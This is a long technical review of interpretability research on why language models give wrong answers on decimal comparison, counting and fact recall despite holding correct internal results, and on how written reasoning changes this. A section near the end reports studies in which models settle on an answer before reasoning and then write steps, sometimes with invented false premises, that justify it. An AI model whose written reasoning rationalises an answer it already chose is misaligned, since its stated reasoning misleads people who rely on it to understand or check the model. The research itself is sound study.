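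Researchers would need about 200 different pairs of each type to estimate an error rate to within 7 percentage points. Each pair should appear in both orders, and with both "larger" and "smaller" in the question. The two wordings distinguish a model that compares by length from one that just tends to write longer numerals. When asked for the smaller number, the first will name the shorter numeral and the second will still name the longer one.

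The test should also record how strongly the model prefers each answer, because two models can make the same choice by different margins. A regression like Sasaki and colleagues' could then estimate how much true value, length, whole-number reading and order in the question each affect that preference. It could also detect a mixture of rules, which might not show in a list of right and wrong answers.

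Half of the pairs, such as 637.7 and 637.40, should have whole-number parts that keep them from looking like dates, verses or familiar software versions. If Llama failed on those as often as on 9.7 and 9.40, a general rule about digits would be the likely cause. If it failed mainly on pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, the associations of those particular numbers would be the better explanation.

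## Letter counting, token counting and fact recall: the same gap in other tasks

Studies from 2026 report that, as in number comparison, models can have the right result internally but output a wrong answer when they count the letters in a word, count repeated words in a list or recall facts. The studies explain this gap in different ways, and their labels don't always match their evidence.

### Three ways to lose a right answer

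Suppose a model answers 1 to "How many p's are in apple?", although a probe can read the correct count, 2, from its internal state. At the last position, where the model produces its answer, "2" may have had the higher logit until a late layer put "1" ahead. The count may instead have stayed at the word "apple" and never reached the last position. Or it may have reached that position and raised the logit of "2", but the logit of "1" was higher throughout.

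| Failure | Probe at the answer position | Logit lens before the last layers | What should restore the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten late | reads the right answer | right answer leads | removing the late component |
| Not routed | fails, though a probe at an earlier position succeeds | right answer doesn't lead | copying the result to the answer position |
| Outweighed | reads the right answer | right answer has support, but a rival leads | raising its logit or lowering the rival's |

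The final logits don't distinguish these failures, because the wrong answer has the highest logit in all of them. In Singhvi's account of Gemma-2-2B, the last layer corrupts a correct comparison, which is overwriting. A constant push towards "Yes" would instead leave the comparison intact but outweigh it.

### Counting the letters in a word

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested twelve Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The correct letter counts in their 10,000 prompts were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so always giving the same number would score 33%. The models did little better. The untuned Qwen and Gemma models answered 1 almost every time, and Llama's answers were spread evenly regardless of the word. Most instruction-tuned models alternated between 1 and 2 and scored around 40%.

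Datta and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each letter and layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes were more than 90% accurate on single tokens in the early layers and more than 80% accurate at the word's last token, but accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt. Some of the information therefore seems to be lost before reaching the answer position, which is evidence of a partial routing failure. They call the loss moderate, so it probably doesn't explain near-chance answers by itself.

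They ran no control task and argue that they didn't need one, because no word appeared in both the training and the test data. That rules out a probe that memorised words, but not one that learned to count. The state at "apple" might hold the word's spelling, and a probe trained only on p could learn to count the p's in it. The model's task is harder because it has to do this for whichever letter the prompt names. Applying the p probe to prompts about other letters would help show whether it reads the spelling or the model's answer. If it still gave the right number of p's, it would be reading the spelling.

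For the late layers, the researchers used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers and tracked the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{model's answer}) - P(\text{right answer})$$

In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last layer's MLP widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention by 9 and its MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last layer's MLP caused nearly all of the change, about 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues conclude that these parts suppress the correct count.

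But the gap can widen without any suppression. Suppose the probabilities of "1" and "2" rise from 10% each before the last layers to 60% and 30% after them. The gap grows from 0 to 30 points, even though the right answer, 2, becomes three times as likely. The wrong answer also has to end up ahead, because the researchers included only cases the model got wrong. To show overwriting, they would need cases in which the right count led at an earlier layer.

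Their activation patching can't settle this, because they kept only prompt pairs where the model favoured the right count on the clean prompt. They found no attention head that consistently carries letter counts to the answer position. They did find a head with a harmful effect in Qwen2.5-3B, head 4 of layer 32. The paper describes layer 32 as the last layer, but the model has 36.

No intervention in the study corrected a count the model had got wrong, and the researchers say they didn't test repairs. The results fit a strong bias towards answering 1, combined with some loss of information about the count between the word and the output. As with Gemma's Yes-bias, a simple test would be to subtract each number's average logit from its logit on every prompt. If the answers became much more accurate, that would mean the count had reached the output but the bias had outweighed it.

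### Counting repeated words

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small instruction-tuned models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats the word ten times, separated by spaces. Qwen2.5-3B and 7B answered correctly. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Every model's tokeniser split the list into ten tokens, so tokenisation can't be the cause of the wrong answers.

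A linear probe on the last token of the prompt recovered the count almost perfectly. In Llama-3.2-1B, it explained over 99% of the variation in the count from the first layer onwards. Venkatesh calls the error a routing failure, in which the count doesn't reach the output. But the probe reads from the answer position, so if the probe is right, the count did reach that position. The paper's other claim, that a late MLP overwrites the count, is the one its experiments can test.

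The probe is weaker evidence of an internal count than its score suggests. Venkatesh used 13 prompts, with lists of 3 to 15 words, and tested the probe on each one after fitting it on the other 12. Each extra "apple" makes the prompt one token longer, so the probe could succeed even if the model's internal state reflected only the length of the prompt. Converting that length into a count requires subtracting the length of the instruction, which the probe can learn from the prompts but the model would have to compute itself.

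The paper had no control with random labels, and adding one wouldn't remove this problem, because length predicts the real labels but not the random ones. A better control would put varying amounts of unrelated text before the list. The near-zero result before the first layer isn't a useful control either, because the last token is the same in every prompt. The probe therefore gets the same input every time, and whatever the model does later, the test gives $1 - (13/12)^2 \approx -0.17$, which is exactly the value in the paper.

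The evidence from interventions is better, at least for Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows results for the MLP in layer 26 of 28, which Venkatesh identifies as the source of the answer 14. The two middle columns show the top-ranked number under the logit lens, and the last two show the model's answer after a change to the MLP.

| Words in the list | Leading before the MLP | Leading after the MLP | Answer with the MLP set to zero | Answer with the MLP set to an average |
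|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 13 |

In the row for ten words, the right answer leads until the MLP replaces it with 14. But 10 also leads for lists of 11 and 12 words, so it may be right for ten words only by coincidence, which makes this row weaker evidence of overwriting.

The last column is stronger evidence. It shows the model's answers after Venkatesh replaced the MLP's output with its average on lists of different words. The answers followed the length of the list and were never more than one off, including on lists of 8 and 15 words, where the model answered 8 and 14. If the average was the same for every length, the rest of the model must have supplied an approximate count that the MLP normally hides. This is consistent with the probe, which explained 95% of the variation at layer 26, meaning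 a typical error of about 0.8 words on these lists.

Llama-3.2-1B is different. Before its suspect MLP, in layer 14 of 16, the leading number was 12 for every test list of 8 to 15 words, so the MLP replaced one fixed number with another. Setting the MLP to zero never produced a right answer and changed the correct 8 on an eight-word list to 7. For the list of ten apples, 10 was among the five highest-scoring tokens from layer 14 on but always scored lower than 8. That looks more like a case where the model had the right answer available but favored a wrong one.

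Putting commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the words made Llama-3.2-3B answer correctly and reversed the effect of the layer 26 MLP, which then favoured 10 over 14. This fix is useful to users, but separators change the input and may also change how the model counts, so the correct answer doesn't show that the model had reached the same count with the spaced list. The paper's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B conflict, with commas restoring the right answer in the main results but not in an appendix.

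### Larger models and a test of the readable count

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled version with lists of different words and seven models of 14 to 72 billion parameters. When a model answered wrong, a probe at the answer position still gave the right count 85% to 96% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels were right about 7% of the time, and always guessing the most common count was right 11% to 26% of the time.

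These controls rule out chance and a lopsided set of answers, but the probe could still be relying on length, because a list with more common words usually has more tokens. The researchers also trained a probe to predict the number the model gave, and it was right only 40% to 76% of the time. The probe fits a straight line, which suits a steadily growing count better than answers that jump to the nearest even number, so its lower accuracy doesn't show that the true count is clearer in the state than the model's own answer.

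Such jumps were common. In one set of results, Qwen2.5-32B was right on every list of 10 items but on only 5% of lists of 11. When the researchers supplied the first digit of "11", the model gave 2 an 89% probability of being the next digit and gave the correct digit, 1, only 11%.

Ait Hou and colleagues tried to stop models from giving even counts for odd-length lists by multiplying the output of a late MLP by −0.5. This corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on those lists in two Qwen models, but only about 5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same mistake. In Qwen, the change fixed 84 answers but broke 182 others. The late MLP therefore affects the answer, but counteracting it doesn't reliably produce a correct count.

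In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested whether models use the count that a probe can read from their internal state. In six open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, they changed the state at the final token along the probe's direction. The answer stayed the same almost everywhere they tried this. Copying the whole final-layer state from a run with a different count did change the first token of the answer, even when they restored the original value along the probe's direction. The readable count at the final token therefore did not produce the answer.

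In three of the six models, the same kind of change did affect the answer when Dai and Fan made it in the middle layers, across the positions of the counted items. The failure could still be one of routing in a broader sense, because the count can affect the answer where the model builds it even if the copy that a probe finds at the end does not. Without such a test, Venkatesh's probe can't show that the count it finds is the one that the late MLP overwrites.

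Large models lose count too. Dai and Fan also measured 205 models on sequences of identical items, and every model whose limit they could determine lost count at some length. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. These measurements use only the models' answers, so they don't show that the largest models fail for the same internal reason as small ones.

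### Recalling a fact

Fact recall allows a cleaner control, because the length of a question doesn't give away the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) gave eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 questions each from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. They looked only at the first token of the answer. They called a failure "readable" if, in the middle layers, the right token scored higher than up to eight decoys, answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other birthplaces.

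The right answer was readable with the logit lens in a minority of failures, 23% to 42%. The logit lens needs no training, so it can't have learned the task itself. With a trained probe, the figure was 27% to 31%. With a probe trained on randomly chosen "right" answers, it was 10% to 15%, close to the 11% chance that a random ranking would put the right token ahead of eight decoys.

The random-label control doesn't rule out that a trained probe learns to pick answers that are right for many questions, without using the question itself. The control probe can't learn this because its "right" answers are random. Ruscio and Thompson acknowledge that they didn't shuffle the answers across facts. Shuffling them among questions of the same kind would leave each answer as common as before and show how much of the difference the common answers explain.

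At the output, they measured the margin between the right token and its strongest rival. They then changed the final state $h$ along the direction $u$ that the readout uses for the right token:

$$h' = h + (T - h \cdot u)\,u$$

where $T$ is the typical value of $h \cdot u$ when the model answers correctly. This put the right token first in 83% to 92% of failures, while random changes of the same size almost never did. Lowering the rival to its typical level in correct answers helped in only 3% to 8%. The right answer usually lost because it had unusually little support, not because the rival had unusually much.

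This repair requires knowing the right answer in advance, and it works whether or not the model had any trace of that answer. It worked 7 to 16 percentage points less often on readable failures than on unreadable ones with a similar margin. The repair also corrects only the start of the answer. When the models continued writing, the complete answer was right in 30% to 38% of the failures.

Copying a model's internal state between two versions of the same question gives more evidence about where the support is lost. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 cases per model in which one prompt format gave the right answer and another didn't. They took the state at the last position, three quarters of the way through the layers, copied it from the successful run into the failing one, and let the remaining layers run. This restored the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most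 12% when the state came from a different question.

The last quarter of the layers therefore usually preserved a well-supported answer. That counts against late overwriting in these cases and suggests that, on the failing prompts, the correct answer had too little support in earlier layers. Of the three failures, the study best supports the one in which a rival answer outweighs the correct one.

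Readout errors can also mislead easily, as an earlier version of the paper shows. It rescaled the final state twice, so for Qwen2.5-3B the top token in its reconstructed logits matched the model's own only 16% of the time. Ruscio and Thompson had concluded that raising the right answer's support almost never helped this model. In the corrected version, which also used different prompts, raising it worked in 91% of failures. The logit lens in the Gemma study also needs checking against the model's own output.

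Their transfer test would also suit the 9.8 and 9.11 error. Sandoval copied states between prompt formats in Llama, but only between runs on the same pair of numbers. The missing control would copy states from a successful run on "Which is bigger: 9.1 or 9.85?", where the second number is correct, into a run that asks about 9.8 and 9.11 in that order. If Llama then chose 9.11, the copied states would encode the position of the answer. If it chose 9.8, they would more likely encode something about the format that lets Llama make the comparison itself.

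## Why harder problems often go right: answering at once and answering after written reasoning

Most of the experiments that examined models' internals made the model answer at once, whereas models usually solve hard mathematics after writing hundreds or thousands of tokens of working. This difference partly explains why models can solve harder problems yet get simple comparisons wrong. But written steps don't always help, and sometimes the answer seems to be fixed before the model writes any.

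### One pass and many

A model that answers at once goes through its layers only once, so a result that appears late may come too late to use. Writing gets around this limit, because each new token enters the next pass at the first layer. If a model with $L$ layers writes $T$ tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain of layers grows from $L$ to

$$L(T+1)$$

A 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens of reasoning runs through 3,232 layers in sequence by the time it produces the first token of its answer. Each pass sends only one token back to the first layer. Later passes can also read the internal states at earlier positions, but information computed at one level of the model can enter a later pass only at that level or above.

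Written reasoning should help most with results that the model computes late. For pairs like 5.7 × 10² and 580, Yuchi and colleagues asked all the models, even GPT-4.1, to give the larger number at once. A model that first writes "5.7 × 10² = 570" then only has to compare two ordinary numbers, which the same small models did without error.

### 9.8 and 9.11 both ways

A model that answers "Which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11?" with just the number commits to an answer at the third token. To be correct, it must by then have lined up the digits after the decimal points, compared 8 with 1, and selected the number to copy. If it compared 8 with 11 instead, it has no later step in which to correct the mistake.

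A model that writes out its reasoning can rewrite the numerals before comparing them. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) includes an example in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, is asked whether 8.11 or 8.9 is greater. The model writes that both whole parts are 8, rewrites 0.9 as 0.90, compares 0.90 with 0.11 and correctly chooses 8.9.

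As with 13.80 in the 2024 tests, even the whole-number reading gives the right order once the zero is added, so the written steps may not correct the model's reading of decimals.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which chose 9.11 over 9.8 in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization*, began in the same way, but it left out the zero and wrote that .11 is greater than .8. The Qwen model is more than four times the size of the DeepSeek model. One answer from each isn't enough to rank them, but the two answers differ in only one step, and a model that skips that step gains little from writing the others.

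### Tests of the same model in both modes

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of how well one model compares decimals with and without written reasoning. The closest records are informal, such as the forum user's counts for several GPT-5 models on a subtraction problem. Controlled tests do exist for other simple tasks.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested a Qwen model and a Gemma model on finding the record at a given position in a long text and on counting the records of a given kind. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on the characters of a string.

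| Task | Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a record by position | Qwen | 13% | 98% |
| Finding a record by position | Gemma | 26% | 78% |
| Counting records of one kind | Qwen | 32% | 96% |
| Counting records of one kind | Gemma | 30% | 62% |
| Character operations, one example given | Qwen3.6-27B | 90% | 82% |

The first two tasks require many small steps in sequence, and a model that writes out its reasoning can take them one at a time. Qwen3.6-27B already did well on character operations without written reasoning, so it had little to gain. *SyntaxBench* suggests that reasoning did more harm than good on those operations because it introduced variations in format. Gemma4-31B scored about the same with and without written reasoning on the four tasks where it was already close to perfect.

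Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, tested 53 models on 14 basic tasks, including comparing two whole numbers. Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 78.9% across the tasks and wrote 379 tokens per answer. Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, averaged 72.2% and wrote 6,066 tokens per answer. Yet the small Phi-4-mini improved from 54.6% to 70.2% with the same kind of training. These are separately trained models, so the differences aren't due to the written steps alone.

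A model also needs enough tokens to finish its reasoning. When Srivastava and colleagues limited reasoning models to 1,024 tokens, accuracy fell from 72% to 44% in one case. A model that stops before giving its answer is marked wrong, even if every comparison it wrote was right. But raising the reasoning effort from low to medium to high did not improve accuracy for GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models.

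### Rivers, mountains and chilli peppers

The best evidence on comparisons comes from questions whose numbers don't appear in the prompt, such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare ten kinds of thing, including rivers, cities, mountains and chilli peppers. They also asked each model for the figures separately, to check whether its choice agreed with its own numbers. They asked about each pair in 12 versions, using six wordings with the names in both orders. Three wordings asked for the larger item and three for the smaller.

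Comparing the figures the models gave produced the right answer more often than the models' direct choices did. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave more accurate figures than some much larger models but did worse at comparing. The gap between figures and choices may be somewhat overstated, because when a reply contained several numbers, the researchers kept the one closest to the truth.

Three cues influenced the choices: which item the question mentioned first, which was more popular (judged by page views), and which name was more closely associated with words like "longest". These cues often agree with the facts, since people look up the Nile partly because it is long. Lehmann and colleagues therefore built a balanced set of questions in which each cue was right half of the time, independently of the other cues and of the model's figures. They then divided a model's accuracy when a cue favoured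 the right answer by its accuracy when the cue favoured the wrong one:

$$RR = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{cue favours the right answer})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{cue favours the wrong answer})}$$

A ratio of 1 means the cue has no effect. Order had the largest effect of any cue in every model. For Qwen3-1.7B its ratio was almost 2, which is what accuracies of 66% in one order and 33% in the other would give. The ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. In most small and medium-sized models, order mattered more than whether the model's own figures were right.

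For the smallest models, a simple regression on the three cues predicted the choices better than the models' own figures did. The comparison slightly favored the regression, because the researchers fitted it to each model's choices but fitted nothing when they used the figures. On average, the regression predicted 59% to 70% of a model's choices, compared with 50% for guessing, so the cues leave a lot unexplained.

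The 32-billion-parameter models were more selective, tending to follow their figures when these were accurate and far apart, and the cues when they weren't. The figures were farther apart when models followed them than when models followed the cues, by 0.04 standard deviations at 1 billion parameters and 0.79 at 32 billion. Lehmann and colleagues describe this as a choice between two strategies.

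A single strategy could also produce this pattern. If a model always adds a fixed preference, say for the first name, to its noisy figures, the figures will determine the answer when they are far apart and the preference will determine it when they are close. Larger models would then differ in how much weight they give the figures, without deciding when to rely on them. The study looked only at outputs, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

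When Lehmann and colleagues had three Qwen3 models reason in writing before answering, accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and agreement between the models' choices and the figures rose by almost as much. The effects of all three cues became negligible in the 8B and 32B models, but order remained decisive in the 1.7B model.

Agreement still stayed well below 100%, partly because models gave different figures when they reasoned. Asked directly, Qwen3-32B gave a height of 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 for Grand Colombier. In its written reasoning it gave 1,482 and 1,547, and it correctly named Mount Davis as the lower. The real heights are 979 and 1,534 metres. The model's answer counts as a disagreement because it conflicts with the figures it gave when asked directly, even though the model compared the figures in its reasoning.

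In many other cases, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce figures to justify it. This is the researchers' impression from reading only a sample of the texts, but other studies have tested it by examining models' internals.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, used a probe to look for the final answer in a model's state at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four tasks with two possible answers, none of which involved comparing numbers. In one task, the model judged whether a sentence about sport was plausible. They randomly varied which answer was A and which was B, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting a preference for a letter.

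These results are for Qwen2.5-7B. The AUC measures how well the probe predicts the answer the model will give after reasoning, whether or not that answer is right.

| Task | Accuracy, answer at once | Accuracy after written steps | AUC of the probe before any steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 75.2% | 87.0% | 100.0% |
| Logical deduction | 78.4% | 88.6% | 77.8% |
| Judging social behaviour | 87.0% | 86.4% | 99.8% |
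| Plausible sports sentences | 79.6% | 87.0% | 96.1% |

Across the five models, the probes were weakest on logical deduction, where written steps generally helped most. Cox and colleagues conclude that models work out those answers while writing.

The row for anachronisms is harder to fit into that account. Accuracy rose by 12 points, yet the answer was perfectly predictable before the model wrote any steps, so the steps can hardly have supplied the missing information. The prompt may have supplied it instead, because its four solved examples included reasoning in one condition and only answers in the other. If so, some of the 2024 recoveries after users asked for steps may also have come from the changed prompt, and the written steps may have added little.

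To test whether the early answer has any influence, Cox and colleagues pushed the model's state towards the opposite answer while it wrote. This flipped the answer in more than half of cases. A model disturbed enough to guess between two options would also flip half of its answers, and large pushes in random directions did level off at about that rate. But the probe's direction always flipped more answers than random ones, which had much less effect in the 7B and 9B models. The push also continued through the tokens of the final answer, so some of its effect may have been on the answer directly rather than through the reasoning.

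In some of the texts that accompanied the flipped answers, the model invented a false premise that supported its new answer. In others, it stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Models made similar errors when comparing decimals. Qwen relied on the false premise that .11 is greater than .8. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded both numbers correctly but then gave an answer that didn't follow. Nobody probed either model before it wrote, so these may be ordinary mistakes made along the way.

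Results are less consistent for models trained to reason at length. Cox and colleagues tested one and could partly predict its answers but rarely flip them. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) instead studied how reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool. They could sometimes decode the decision before the first reasoning token, and steering flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test.

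In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes could read two reasoning models' final answers early on MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, well before the written text revealed them. On harder questions, the probes could read the answer only as the reasoning progressed. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that even on harder benchmarks, 32% to 67% of reasoning tokens came after the model's predicted answer had last changed. The other third or more came before that change, and the steps in them could have determined the answer.

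*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) looked for early answers in a smaller reasoning model and did not find them. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, a probe predicted the model's final multiple-choice answer correctly 29% of the time, compared with 27% for always choosing the most common letter. Its accuracy reached 92% only at the end. Just before the model first mentioned an option that it later rejected, the probe predicted that option 79% of the time. A probe can therefore detect what the model is about to write and appear to have found a decision. However, this probe processed only 64 tokens at a time, so it may have missed answers that a better one would find.

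If the pattern in *Reasoning Theater* extends to decimals, written steps are least likely to change the answer on questions that look easy, such as "Which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11?" The model may already have an answer before it writes any steps, and the steps may then justify that answer. On a hard problem, it has no such answer to justify. This would help explain why models get simple comparisons wrong while solving harder problems, but testing it requires a probe on decimal pairs before the reasoning starts.

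### Two kinds of difficulty

The best systems now make few errors on mathematics that people find hard. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated in September 2026. When the tier launched in July 2025, with an earlier version of the problem set, the best score was about 5%. Researchers' findings about the internals of much smaller models don't show how a system like Astra compares decimals.

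A problem is hard for people when it requires ideas or knowledge that few of them have. For a model answering in one pass, difficulty depends more on how many steps rely on earlier ones, how clear the wording is, and how often similar text appeared in training. A question can therefore be easy for people and hard for a model, or the reverse. Problems in hard benchmarks also rarely depend on how an ambiguous decimal is read, because the people who write them want each problem to have one answer.

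Srivastava and colleagues report a gap of this kind within the Qwen2.5 family, where models that score over 95% on GSM8K's school-level word problems score below 75% on the 14 basic tasks. But those tasks include sorting and adding lists of up to 64 numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. Adding 64 numbers is simple in principle, but it takes 63 additions, and one mistake can make the total wrong. Many GSM8K problems need only a few calculations.

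The numbers themselves can also make a problem harder without changing the reasoning it requires. An earlier study, GSM-Symbolic, had replaced the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems and taken the lower scores as a sign that models don't really reason. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also noticed that the new problems contained larger numbers, and measured this for each problem as

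$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

where the sum runs over the whole numbers written as digits in the text. A problem with the numbers 12 and 30 has a $\gamma$ of about 2.6, and changing them to 120 and 300 raises it to 4.6, though the solution follows the same steps. Once Długosz and colleagues accounted for $\gamma$, the change was no longer significant in half of the eight models.

The contrast between solving hard problems and failing easy ones also comes partly from which examples people repeat. The 9.11 question became famous because models failed it, while people rarely post the comparisons that models get right. Even the small models that Bhardia and colleagues tested, which answered in one pass, rarely made mistakes when comparing four-digit whole numbers.
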